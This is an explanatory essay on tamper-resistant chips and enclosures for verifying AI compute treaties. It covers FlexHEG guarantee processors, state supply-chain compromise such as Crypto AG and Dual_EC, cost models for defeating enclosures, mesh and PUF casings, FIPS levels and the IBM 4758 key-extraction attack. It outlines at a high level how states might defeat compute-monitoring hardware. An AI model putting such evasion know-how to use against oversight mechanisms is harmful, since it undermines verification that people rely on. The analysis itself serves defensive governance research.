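# Tamper-Resistant Chips and State Adversaries: Can Secure Hardware Be Trusted, and Could Audits Show It?

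## What does it mean to trust a chip?

Tamper-resistant chips are computer chips built to keep secrets and report truthfully on their own state, even when whoever physically holds them wants otherwise. Banks keep cryptographic keys in them. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how iPhones use them to block unauthorised applications and how Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Researchers have also proposed using them for the harder job of helping governments check whether other governments keep their agreements about artificial intelligence.

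Suppose that two countries, A and B, agree to limit the training of AI models, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Their agreement could set a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as a quantity of computation above which a violation becomes possible. The European Union's AI Act already contains a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), and developers of general-purpose models trained with more than this have extra duties. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU, like the United States and Britain, has relied on figures that developers report themselves. A rival government would want more than that, but A will not let B's inspectors read everything in its data centres, because they would obtain A's models, data and code. One answer is for each chip in A's data centres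 to keep a record of its work and for B to receive a short signed statement that the total stayed under the limit, with the same arrangement for B's chips.

B now has to believe a statement from a machine in A's building, behind A's guards. A's engineers may have opened it and changed what it counts, or copied the secret it uses to sign. The chip's maker can be as much of a problem as its owner. If B bought its own chips from a company in A, it may wonder whether the company hid something in them on its government's orders, such as a channel that leaks B's secrets or a switch that shuts down B's data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, warns that separate monitoring devices could also hide functions for espionage or sabotage. The worst case for B is a chip that A both made and owns. Baker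 and colleagues say that this combination, an untrusted supplier and an operator who has to prove its claims, most needs heavy security measures.

Most existing uses of secure chips are less demanding than a treaty would be. A bank that buys a hardware security module, a sealed device for cryptographic keys, wants it to work, so the bank and the maker share the aim of keeping thieves out. Export control is harder because the maker's government distrusts the owner. CNAS proposed that exported AI chips should need a periodically renewed licence, so that the authorities could cut off a chip whose owner had obtained it illegally. That scheme can go ahead whatever the owner thinks of the maker, whereas a treaty needs both parties' agreement.

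Nuclear arms inspectors and the countries they inspect have faced this two-sided distrust for decades. When inspectors use an instrument to measure another country's nuclear material, the host fears that the instrument will carry secrets away, and the inspectors fear that it will give false readings. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, call the host's check certification and the inspectors' check authentication. Either check is fairly easy alone, but doing both is hard because each side wants to be the last to handle the instrument and neither wants the other to build it. The solution in the slides starts with joint design and a random choice among several identical copies.

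### From design source to data centre

Engineers write a chip's design source in a hardware description language, a kind of programming language for circuits, and buy ready-made blocks from other firms. Anyone who can edit the source, such as an employee, a supplier of one of the blocks, or an intelligence service that has recruited either, can add a function that is not in the specification. Software then translates the source into a netlist, which lists the standard cells (the small ready-made circuits that make up a digital chip) and the wires between them. Further software arranges the cells and wires in a layout file, which is the final geometric description of the chip. Whoever controls this software could change the circuit without touching the source. Repeating the translation to check that it gives the same result is difficult. Baker and colleagues cite an Amazon figure of 20,000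 to 100,000 parallel computing cores for a single modern design, and the software may not produce the same output twice.

The layout file goes to the foundry, the factory that builds the chip in silicon. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Foundry staff could add a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuitry, by altering the file or the masks they make from it. Packaging firms then cut the wafer into chips, test them, and mount them with memory and other parts. They could substitute a chip or add an extra component. Around this stage, somebody loads the first firmware, the low-level software that starts the device, and sets up the device's secret key. Anyone who copies that key can later forge the device's reports from anywhere.

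During delivery, carriers, warehouse staff, or an agency that intercepts the shipment could open the device or replace it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a less noticeable attack, in which someone diverts some of the AI chips before the factory adds the security component. Those chips would send no reports at all.

The owner then has the device in its own building for years, with as much time as it likes. The maker still has some power over the device, since it usually signs the firmware updates, but neither of them can easily repair the silicon. *Flexible Hardware-based Security-aware Mechanisms and Architectures*, a thesis from the Technical University of Darmstadt, gives the impossibility of patching a circuit after fabrication as one reason to stop assuming that hardware is a reliable foundation. The alternative is to replace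 the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that 4 million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

Hardware security researchers often assume that the chip's designer is honest but that the foundry or packaging firm may not be. Rival states can't assume that the designer is honest. Baker and colleagues consider a coordinated government effort in which designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all collude against the other side. Several of the security experts they interviewed said this was unlike the attackers they normally plan for.

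### Signatures, device keys and the root of trust

B needs to know that a report came from the right chip and that nobody changed it on the way. Digital signatures let B check both. The chip holds a secret number, its private key, and B holds a matching number, the public key, which anyone may know. The chip uses the message and the private key to compute a third number, the signature. B's check succeeds only if that private key produced that signature for exactly that message, so altering one digit makes it fail. In practice, nobody can work out the private key from the public one. If both ends instead share a single secret, anyone who can check a message can also forge one, which makes this method poorly suited to a treaty with many members. Draelos recommended public-key methods for multilateral monitoring for nuclear tests in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test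 ban treaty*.

Every chip needs its own device key, so that B can tell chips apart and remove a compromised one from the list. A device signs statements about its hardware and software with its attestation key, and checking those statements from elsewhere is called remote attestation. A device with secure boot also checks signatures itself, and runs only firmware that carries an approved one. When it starts, a small program fixed in the silicon checks the next program before running it, that program checks the one after, and so on up to the operating system.

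Nothing checks the first program. Together with the circuits and keys it uses, it forms the root of trust. Every other security claim about the device depends on this root behaving correctly. If it is faulty or malicious, all the later checks can pass without showing that the device is secure. Baker and colleagues add that a chip could contain even a sound, published root of trust as a decoy that doesn't control the parts that matter.

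Signatures cannot show that the signed measurement was accurate. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, an older paper from Sandia National Laboratories, presents a way of linking several authentication channels so that a host and a monitor, each presumed deceitful, can accept the same data. Each has to trust only the part it contributed, and nobody can forge the data undetected unless all the parties conspire. The abstract describes "a complete technical solution", but the scheme assumes that a suitable measuring system exists and that cheating happens only to its data, by forgery, modification or retransmission. With AI chips, the measuring system is itself in doubt, and a false count could carry a valid signature.

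### Resisting tampering, recording it, reacting to it

Chips and their casings can be designed to deal with tampering in three ways. Tamper-resistant ones make interference difficult, as a safe's thick steel makes it slow and expensive to get inside. Tamper-evident ones leave a trace that an inspector can find, like a jam jar lid with a button that pops up when the seal breaks. The button doesn't keep anyone out, but it shows the next person that the jar has been opened. Tamper-responsive ones detect interference and react at once by erasing keys or disabling the device, like a cash box that sprays the banknotes with dye when a robber forces it. "Tamper-resistant" is also used as a general name for all three types.

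A secure enclosure is a physical casing around a chip, board or rack that does one or more of these jobs. It is easy to confuse with a secure enclave, which is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine.

The protection B needs depends on what it wants to be sure of. If B wants to find out whether A's statements about the past were true, tamper evidence is enough, provided that inspectors can visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* describes checking for modified chips as easy, given good tamper-evident chips. But tamper evidence doesn't stop A from openly breaking a seal and training whatever it likes the next day. Petrie and Aarne therefore match tamper evidence to covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to get away with it, and tamper response to overt adversaries, who will break the rules openly.

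### Trusted, trustworthy, and shown to be so

In security engineering, calling a component "trusted" means only that people rely on it, so if it fails, whatever depends on it fails too. A trustworthy component deserves that reliance because it does what its specification describes and nothing else.

A chip can be trusted without being trustworthy, or the reverse. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical future crisis in which governments rely, as a stopgap, on commercial security hardware whose production no international body has monitored. Those governments would be trusting chips without knowing whether they were trustworthy. Conversely, a chip that A made honestly and never tampered with is trustworthy, but B, looking at it from outside, may have no way to tell it from a doctored one.

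Evidence that a chip is secure is separate from its actual security, and one party may have evidence that another lacks. A may have watched the whole production line while B saw none of it. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, defines authentication as measures that provide confidence in the accuracy of monitoring equipment and show that the data came from that equipment, at the right time and unaltered. The parties also need different levels of confidence. MacArthur and colleagues write that the host requires total confidence that its secrets are safe, while the monitor requires "appropriate" confidence in the readings. For a treaty on AI chips, good engineering would achieve very little without evidence that the other side can accept.

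### The FlexHEG proposal

The most explicit attempt to satisfy both sides with one device is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept and, in a talk, presented it as a set of security requirements for hardware that would protect confidentiality, integrity and availability without compromising the owner's trust or opening a covert channel for surveillance. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG) (2024)* set out the idea in August 2024. An interim report followed that month, and a three-part report, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, came out in 2025. Baker and colleagues put 2024 research grants for FlexHEG at $4.1 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists Jaan Tallinn,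 the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson as the funders of that year's round.

The design has two main parts. The first is a guarantee processor, a small auxiliary computer that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can access the data and instructions that pass between them. It can encrypt data, sign statements and keep a running count of computation, and the guarantee processors on different chips can combine their counts. Suppose three groups of chips contributed 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁴ operations to one model. The processors add these to get 9 × 10²⁴ and sign a statement that the model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. B learns that A kept to the limit, but not the exact figure or anything else about the model.

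The second part is a secure enclosure around both chips. If its sensors detect a break-in, it wipes the secrets inside, including the key that signs the statements, and it can optionally destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. In the strictest version, the guarantee processor also enforces rules. It might block a training run that exceeds a limit, and it might stop the AI chip altogether unless the owner installs an update about every three months. A chosen group of states would have to sign each update, so that no government could change the rules alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) therefore describes claims about a chip's past behaviour and also claims about its future behaviour, which are the ones that need a tamper-responsive enclosure.

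Making the guarantee processor's design open source would address distrust of its maker, because anyone could read the design, look for back doors, and compare it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. A small separate processor suits this better than a whole AI chip, whose design is a trade secret and far more complicated. Petrie and Aarne also want the extra hardware to add little to the cost. As a rough guess, they would tolerate an increase of 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances and up to 20% with high-level political backing. They expect commercial demand to help pay for the early work, because AI companies already want to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. A guarantee processor could encrypt the weights so that only particular other devices could use them.

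The memo requires that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, without leaving the device permanently inoperable. The interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), asks for chips "robust to tampering even from state-level adversaries", but later concedes that it is unclear whether a nation-state could already defeat the best enclosures, and at what cost per device. Both documents cover security during manufacture in less depth. The memo leaves the security of the assembly chain out of scope, and the interim report states only a belief that random inspections and other measures could be sufficient.

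By 2025 the proposal had become more modest. Petrie and colleagues still aimed to resist states, but they judged that early versions probably could not achieve the original vision of flawless devices that enforce rules by themselves and tell the authorities nothing. They now expect occasional physical inspections, which require a register of who owns each chip and where it is. The memo had expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026 Ansari still classified on-chip metering of computation, including FlexHEG designs, as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari also argued that tamper evidence of the kind nuclear inspectors use was a better goal than absolute tamper-proofing.

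## What can a state do that other attackers cannot?

Most techniques for attacking a chip are open to anyone who can pay for them. Chipmakers run failure-analysis laboratories to find out why a product broke. Technicians there strip off a chip's packaging, photograph its layers, touch single wires with microscopic probes, and cut or rejoin wires with a focused ion beam, a narrow stream of charged atoms that can remove or deposit material. Some universities own the same equipment. But a state can secretly keep such a laboratory working on one target for years, and it can order the chip's manufacturer to help.

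Ansari divides the attackers of AI chips into three tiers. Commercial firms that want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties alter weakly protected firmware or disguise their workloads, and mostly leave the silicon alone. Well-funded non-state groups in permissive countries can also carry out a few physical attacks, such as measuring a chip's power use to work out a key. Ansari expects full reverse engineering and circuit editing only from nation states.

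RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* uses a finer scale of five "operational capacity" levels, OC1 to OC5. It concerns the theft of AI models, so the levels describe whole operations, including hacking and spying, and not only work on chips. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the definitions:

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical operation |
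|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1, with limited expertise | days | up to $1,000 | hobbyist hacking |
| OC2 | 1, broadly capable | weeks | up to $10,000 | a professional hacker's opportunistic attack |
| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals | months | up to $1 million | crime syndicates; also insiders, who have fewer resources but better access |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | a year | up to $10 million | a standard operation by a leading state |
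| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion | a top priority of one of the most capable states |

The top two levels also include advantages that are hard to buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. By these definitions, the leading countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. RAND's matching security levels become vaguer at the top. A level 4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, while a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations.

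Estimates of what states can do are uncertain, and probably too low. RAND cites testimony in which the FBI director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, but nobody has published how many of them could take a chip apart. The experts RAND consulted agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

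### Power over the people who make the hardware

A government can pass a law requiring companies to help it, whereas a criminal group that wants help from inside a chip company has to bribe or blackmail someone. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers order telecommunications companies to keep the ability to remove encryption they have applied, and forbids the companies to reveal the order.

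A government can also buy the company. For decades the Swiss firm Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. *The Intelligence Coup of the Century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation based partly on a classified CIA history, reported that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the firm in 1970 for $5.75 million and had it sell machines whose encryption they could break. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The customers included Iran, India and Pakistan. Both agencies declined to comment, but American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were authentic. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they suspected the firm had Western ties, but Switzerland's neutrality reassured the other buyers.

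Governments also help write the technical standards that chips follow. In 2006 the US standards agency, NIST, published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the unpredictable numbers that encryption needs. It used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed in 2007 that whoever chose the points could know a secret number e for which P = eQ. With e and about 32 bytes of output, that person could work out the generator's internal state and predict every later number. Shumow and Ferguson did not allege that anyone had done this.

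Six years later, in the New York Times article *N.S.A. Able to Foil Basic Safeguards of Privacy on Web*, Perlroth, Larson and Shane (2013) reported on documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. The documents indicated that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, had engineered the weakness and become the standard's "sole editor". Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security firm RSA $10 million under a contract that made the method the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied ever intending to weaken its products. NIST withdrew the method in 2014. The case against the NSA is strong, but it rests on documents rather than a demonstration, because nobody has published e.

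An agency that plants a weakness for its own use can't be sure that no one else will use it, and someone else did later use the same design. In 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that it had found unauthorised code in its firewall software. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues (2016) found in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* that an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with another in 2012, which would have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic.

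States can also intercept a product on its way to the customer, without interfering with its design or manufacture. A June 2010 report by an NSA manager, included in Glenn Greenwald's book *No Place to Hide* (2014), describes how staff intercepted servers and routers bound for surveillance targets, took them to a secret location, installed implants, repackaged them and sent them on. One implant made contact with the NSA several months after delivery. A photograph showed staff opening a box from Cisco, the network equipment maker. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, protested to President Obama, and the company denied helping any government to weaken its products. Greenwald wrote that the agency put a factory seal back on the packages, so customers could not have relied on an intact, ordinary commercial seal as evidence that a package had not been opened.

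American agencies appear in all three cases, largely because American documents leaked. The record can't show how often other states do the same.

A state might not need to infiltrate anything to weaken AI chips covered by a treaty. Both parties would want a say in the design, so state A's engineers could take part in it. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a state that steers the design of the secure enclosure so that it fails to stop one particular laser attack. If state B's experts found the weakness, A could call it an honest mistake. Petrie and Aarne admit that such flaws "may be highly difficult to confidently protect against".

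Ansari considers supply-chain compromise a more serious threat from states than laboratory attacks, because a back door added during design or at the foundry reaches every chip in a production run. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed countermeasures from design through manufacturing and concluded that no single one gives enough protection.

### Covert and overt adversaries

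A state's capabilities matter less if it is afraid to use them. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, introduced a model of an attacker that will break any rule, but only if it expects to get away with it. This covert adversary falls between the two kinds of attacker that cryptographers had usually assumed, one that follows a protocol's rules and merely tries to learn more than it should, and one that will do anything at all. The first assumption is often too generous, and protocols that protect against the second kind of attacker are inefficient.

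CNAS sorts the settings in which governments might use secure chips into minimally, covertly and openly adversarial ones, based on how openly an attacker will act. Ansari's tiers and RAND's levels measure an attacker's capacity instead. A designer has to know both, because the same OC5 state could act covertly while it wants the treaty to survive and openly once it withdraws.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya says that a covert adversary is deterred when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If the loss would be ten times the expected gain, any detection probability above 10% is enough. Cankaya concludes that covert adversaries are far cheaper to defend against, because a single successful random check is enough to expose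 them.

That advantage is smaller than it looks. Cankaya points out that A can practise in secret on copies of the equipment and use only the attacks that work reliably. B also can't tell from an alarm alone what caused it. A signature might fail because A tampered with the chip, because a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or because the checking software mishandled an unusual case. If A can pass off each anomaly as a malfunction, it faces few consequences, but if B treats every fault as cheating, false alarms will end the agreement. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree beforehand on an investigation procedure that ends with a finding of either error or malice. Even then, a government that expected a lead in AI to be decisive might accept a high risk of being caught.

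### What counts as failure

Petrie and Aarne consider four uses of FlexHEG, each with different threats that the device would have to withstand. In one, domestic oversight, a government checks whether AI companies follow its rules. The system fails if a company breaks a rule undetected, say by training a model above a limit. Companies are covert adversaries and have to worry about whistleblowers, so Petrie and Aarne expect them to involve only a few trusted employees and to tamper with only as many chips as they could report lost. They might prefer firmware flaws, which they could pass off as innocent. But conspiracies can be larger than that, as when dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the technical changes used to cheat in emissions tests.

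In treaty verification, the system fails when B accepts a false statement from A. The adversary is now a state, but still a covert one, because B doesn't need the system to detect a state that openly refuses to comply. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a covert state operation might involve hundreds of specialists, but history suggests that this is too low. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Soviet Union built a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it only in 1992.

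The hardware has to do more for treaty enforcement, because the chips are supposed to stop A from breaking the limit at all. The system fails if A can run large numbers of chips without permission, even if it does so openly. A could openly assign thousands of experts to look for a flaw in the guarantee logic, and once they found one, they might be able to exploit it on every chip in the country. The system also fails if B uses it to sabotage A's chips. Petrie and Aarne mention outright disruption as well as subtle, unpredictable errors like those caused by Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges.

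The fourth use is protecting AI systems from theft. Here the owner is no longer the adversary and wants the device to work. But this protection fails if the model's weights are stolen from even one chip once, whether by an outside attacker or a dishonest employee. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields to rank work on AI security. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth in importance. The paper adds that AI companies face threats from states that no company can deal with alone.

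### What an attack costs per chip

Petrie and Aarne consider a device secure enough when bypassing its security costs more than it is worth to most actors in most circumstances. Their comparison with the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations harder through impromptu inspections, is a poor one because the convention has no inspection system and the Soviet biological weapons programme continued despite it. The standard is still sensible, and simple arithmetic shows how much it depends on what the device is used for.

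Let F be the one-off cost of developing an attack, m the cost of carrying it out on each chip, and N the number of chips. Then

total cost = F + mN.

Suppose, for illustration, that A spends $50 million developing a way through the enclosure and then $5,000 per chip to free 100,000 chips from their restrictions. The total is $550 million, or $5,500 per chip, and it fits within an OC5 budget. At the $30,000 price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100, the attack adds about 18% to the cost of the hardware. Against a state that had openly left the treaty, this enclosure would do little more than add that cost.

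The development cost per chip is higher when A frees fewer chips. Freeing 1,000 chips would cost $55,000 each, so A would do better to buy unrestricted ones if it could find them at the normal price. The two options cost the same at 2,000 chips. To steal one secret, A needs to break only one chip (N = 1), which costs $50,005,000, or about five times an OC4 budget and a twentieth of an OC5 budget. That would be far too much to pay for an ordinary password, but it might be a low price for the weights of a leading AI model.

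The result is sensitive to m. Ansari argues that physical attacks do not scale, which amounts to saying that m is large. This is plausible for editing circuits chip by chip. But if A's experts find a firmware flaw that they can exploit by loading a file, m is close to zero, and attacking a million chips costs hardly more than attacking one.

Defenders can try to raise m, the attacker's cost per chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small locks across each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits they control. The design aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, mainly by a secret non-state project with $1 billion. If the project spent $50 million on development, defeating the locks would have to cost more than $95,000 per chip to put 10,000 chips beyond its budget. Petrie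 calls a state that openly tries to unlock its chips the "ambitious" version of the threat to defend against.

Chips that destroy themselves when they detect an attack also raise A's costs. Suppose the tamper response ruins half of the chips A tries to open. Each success then takes, on average, two attempts at $5,000 each and one lost chip at $30,000. Including its share of the development cost, each working chip costs A $40,500 instead of $5,500, and 100,000 of them cost about $4 billion. A would also have to start with 200,000 chips.

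F is harder for a defender to rely on. RAND warns that states develop attack methods and reuse them many times, so one more operation costs them much less than the full price. If A had already paid to defeat the same enclosure for another purpose, F would be zero in this calculation, and the single secret would cost A $5,000.

The model leaves out the risk of being caught, which gives a covert attacker a reason to alter fewer chips. If opening the enclosure always left a mark and A needed 10,000 altered chips for a secret training run, an inspector would have a good chance of finding one. The device could therefore be quite adequate for verifying a treaty. It would not restrain A after A had expelled the inspectors, and it would not protect an AI model's weights from a thief who needed to open only one device.

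## How well do sealed enclosures keep attackers out?

How hard it is to open a sealed device depends on what its makers put in the walls. Protecting secrets physically is an old idea. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes naval codebooks weighted to sink when thrown overboard and Russian code pads printed on cellulose nitrate, which burns furiously. These worked only if someone saw the enemy coming in time to get rid of them. Later cipher machines erased their own key settings when anyone opened the case, and today's tamper-responsive modules do much the same electronically.

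Banks created the commercial market for hardware security modules, which they bought to check customers' PINs without letting their own staff learn the keys. In early modules, the power for the key memory ran through switches on the lid, so opening the lid wiped the keys. Attackers could avoid the switches by cutting through the casing somewhere else. Makers added light and tilt sensors, but Anderson writes that the difficult opponent was the maintenance engineer, who could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. In a bank, such an engineer is a rogue employee, but under a treaty the engineers who service A's chips all work for A and could be acting on its orders.

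### How a tamper-responsive module works

The better modules have a conductive mesh on every side. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, examined an IBM module. Its whole circuit board is wrapped in a flexible plastic envelope with four layers of thin, zigzagging conductive tracks. On the most sensitive layer, the tracks are at most 0.3 mm apart. A circuit inside continuously measures the tracks' electrical resistance, which changes if a drill cuts a track or a tool connects two. The pattern differs from device to device, so an attacker who has mapped one envelope doesn't know where the tracks run in the next. Hard, opaque resin covers the mesh and makes it difficult to peel away.

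Some designs measure capacitance, which is how much electric charge neighbouring conductors can hold between them. An approaching probe changes this value, so the circuit can detect the probe before it breaks anything.

Other sensors detect attacks that don't begin with a hole. A light sensor reacts if daylight gets in. A temperature sensor is necessary because the type of memory that holds the keys keeps its contents longer without power when it is cold. It can keep them for several seconds below about −20°C and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which might give an attacker time to cut in and read the keys. Voltage sensors detect glitches, brief disturbances of the power supply that can make a processor skip a security check. Petrie and Aarne also suggest radiation and laser sensors, spread around the enclosure so that each can trigger the response by itself and an attacker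 can't disable them all at a single point.

When a sensor trips, the module erases its keys, which makes everything else it has stored in encrypted form unreadable. Erasing the keys takes very little time because they are kept in memory that needs constant power. This step has failed in the past. Anderson describes a module that had held the same master keys for years, until their values burned into the memory. When it was next switched on, about 90% of the relevant bits came up with their old values, which was enough to reconstruct the keys.

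All of this has to keep working when the module is unplugged, so the module needs a battery from the day it leaves the factory. If the battery runs down, the keys disappear and nobody can be sure the casing is still intact. Temperature alarms also complicate shipping, since aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C. Immler and colleagues report that makers typically send these modules by priority delivery, in insulated boxes with gel packs. Some that Anderson's group bought on eBay did not work when they arrived.

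### Casings that need no battery

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, can remove the need for a battery by making the casing the source of the key. No two casings are made exactly alike, and a circuit can measure the small differences and turn them into a number. Immler and colleagues built such covers using ordinary technology for flexible circuit boards and collected statistics on 115 of them. An envelope the same group designed in 2018 had needed a customised manufacturing process.

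At the factory, a circuit under the cover measures the capacitances between the mesh's electrodes and derives a key from them. It encrypts the device's sensitive data with this key and then discards the key. It keeps "helper data" to correct for noise, because two measurements of the same cover never agree perfectly. Each time the device starts, the circuit checks for cut or joined tracks, measures the capacitances again, and uses the helper data to rebuild the key. Then it decrypts the data and keeps monitoring the cover while the device runs.

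Drilling through the cover while the power is off sets off no alarm, but the hole changes the cover's capacitances, so the circuit can't rebuild the right key at the next start. A device that is switched off also has no stored key for an attacker to find.

In their position paper *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, Obermaier and Immler (2018) argued that researchers should put more effort into casings like these. They wrote that batteries allow instant detection, but that a circuit running on very little battery power is poorly suited to sensitive measurements. The 2019 cover was still a modest step. Its designers aimed for protection comparable to the second-highest level of the American standard, considered only attempts to penetrate the mesh, and assumed holes at least 0.3 mm wide. They reasoned that a useful attack would need several such holes or a single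 one of 3 to 6 mm. That seems fair for a thief with a drill, but a state laboratory might need fewer or smaller holes.

Petrie and Aarne see further limits to PUF casings for AI chips. A casing would still need active sensors while the chip is running, because rebuilding the key may take seconds and some attacks call for a response within milliseconds. A casing is also better at protecting secrets than at preventing forbidden use, because destroying the key stops people from using the chip only if the chip can't run without something that the key encrypted, such as its firmware. Even then, one disloyal employee of the manufacturer could leak an unencrypted copy of that firmware and unlock every chip.

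A mesh has to cover the whole surface it protects, which becomes expensive for something as large as a server. Radio waves offer an alternative. In their talk *Enclosure-PUF*, Zenger, Holin and Steinschulte presented a method of checking ordinary computers for tampering by measuring how electromagnetic waves travel inside them. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a version for systems in a metal case. A few antennas inside the case exchange signals, which bounce off the surfaces around them. Anything pushed into the case should alter the pattern of echoes.

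The technique can cover an entire 19-inch server, but the echoes also change for harmless reasons, such as spinning fans. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds a panel whose reflections a computer can adjust, and shows that tuning it makes detection more sensitive and robust. Petrie and Aarne caution that an earlier prototype had been tested only with metal probes, and metal disturbs radio waves more than most materials do.

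### What a Level 4 certificate covers

Buyers usually judge these modules by FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which has four levels. For physical protection, Level 1 requires only components of ordinary production quality. Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings that show damage. Level 3 requires a strong enclosure and a circuit that erases the keys when someone opens a cover or door. Level 4 requires the module to detect penetration from any direction and immediately erase its keys, and to protect itself when the temperature or voltage leaves the normal range.

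Anderson writes that under earlier versions of the standard, the gap between Levels 3 and 4 was huge, and experts often found Level 3 devices easy to attack. Level 4 devices also differ a good deal from one another. Immler and colleagues compared IBM's module with one from HP, whose covers had a much coarser mesh. Its tracks were 1 mm wide and formed a single loop that could not vary from device to device. HP's module held certificates at both Level 3 and Level 4, and the only difference the researchers could see was that the Level 4 version also erased its keys outside a certain temperature range.

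Gekker and colleagues point out that FIPS 140-3 was not explicitly designed with nation-state attackers in mind. A certificate is also evidence about a design, but B would want to know about the particular devices in A's building, which is a problem for audits. Even a secure enclosure can contain insecure software.

### The IBM 4758 and its successors

The IBM 4758, the leading commercial cryptographic processor of the early 2000s, shows how much the software matters. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* describes it as the first device to pass evaluation at Level 4 of the original standard, FIPS 140-1. It was a card that fitted inside a PC and cost about $4,000. IBM intended it to stop "funded organisations", the top class in the company's ranking of attackers, which covered teams of specialists with great resources and the most advanced tools.

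Anderson and his students put much effort into attacking the card between 2000 and 2005 and never worked out how to defeat its hardware. But two of the Cambridge researchers, Michael Bond and Richard Clayton, got the keys out without opening it. Most banks that used the card ran IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture on it, a program that accepted commands from the PC. In November 2001 the two announced that they could make this program export "any and all" of its keys for DES and triple DES, the encryption methods banks then used. They needed about 20 minutes of uninterrupted access, according to the copy of the announcement that aleph1 (2001) posted to the Bugtraq security mailing list. Finextra's *students crack bank security systems* reported that they used off-the-shelf equipment, and that a US government agency had validated the physical security of such devices but not their software.

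In a later account, *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, Clayton and Bond describe gathering the data they needed in a single ten-minute session. They had only a few days to finish the computation, because the bank's monitoring might have exposed them. Todd Arnold of IBM (2002) replied on Bugtraq that the company had fixed the flaw to the researchers' satisfaction, and that nobody had reported a real attack using the method. Cards running other software were not vulnerable.

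Anderson attributes the weaknesses in IBM's program largely to the need to stay compatible with older products, and he thinks most competing modules were worse. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a software flaw in a Gemalto module that let them install their own firmware and download all its secrets. A FlexHEG device could be attacked the same way, because its guarantee processor has to accept updates and answer requests.

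The record against physical attacks since then is good but short. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a Level 4 rating, from IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. The number may have grown, since Utimaco now promotes that level to cloud providers and firms that hold cryptocurrency in *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*. Makers publish little about their defences, so outside researchers have had less to work with than they did on the 4758. The 4758's resistance to a university team over five years is therefore more informative, though such a team has a far smaller budget than a state.

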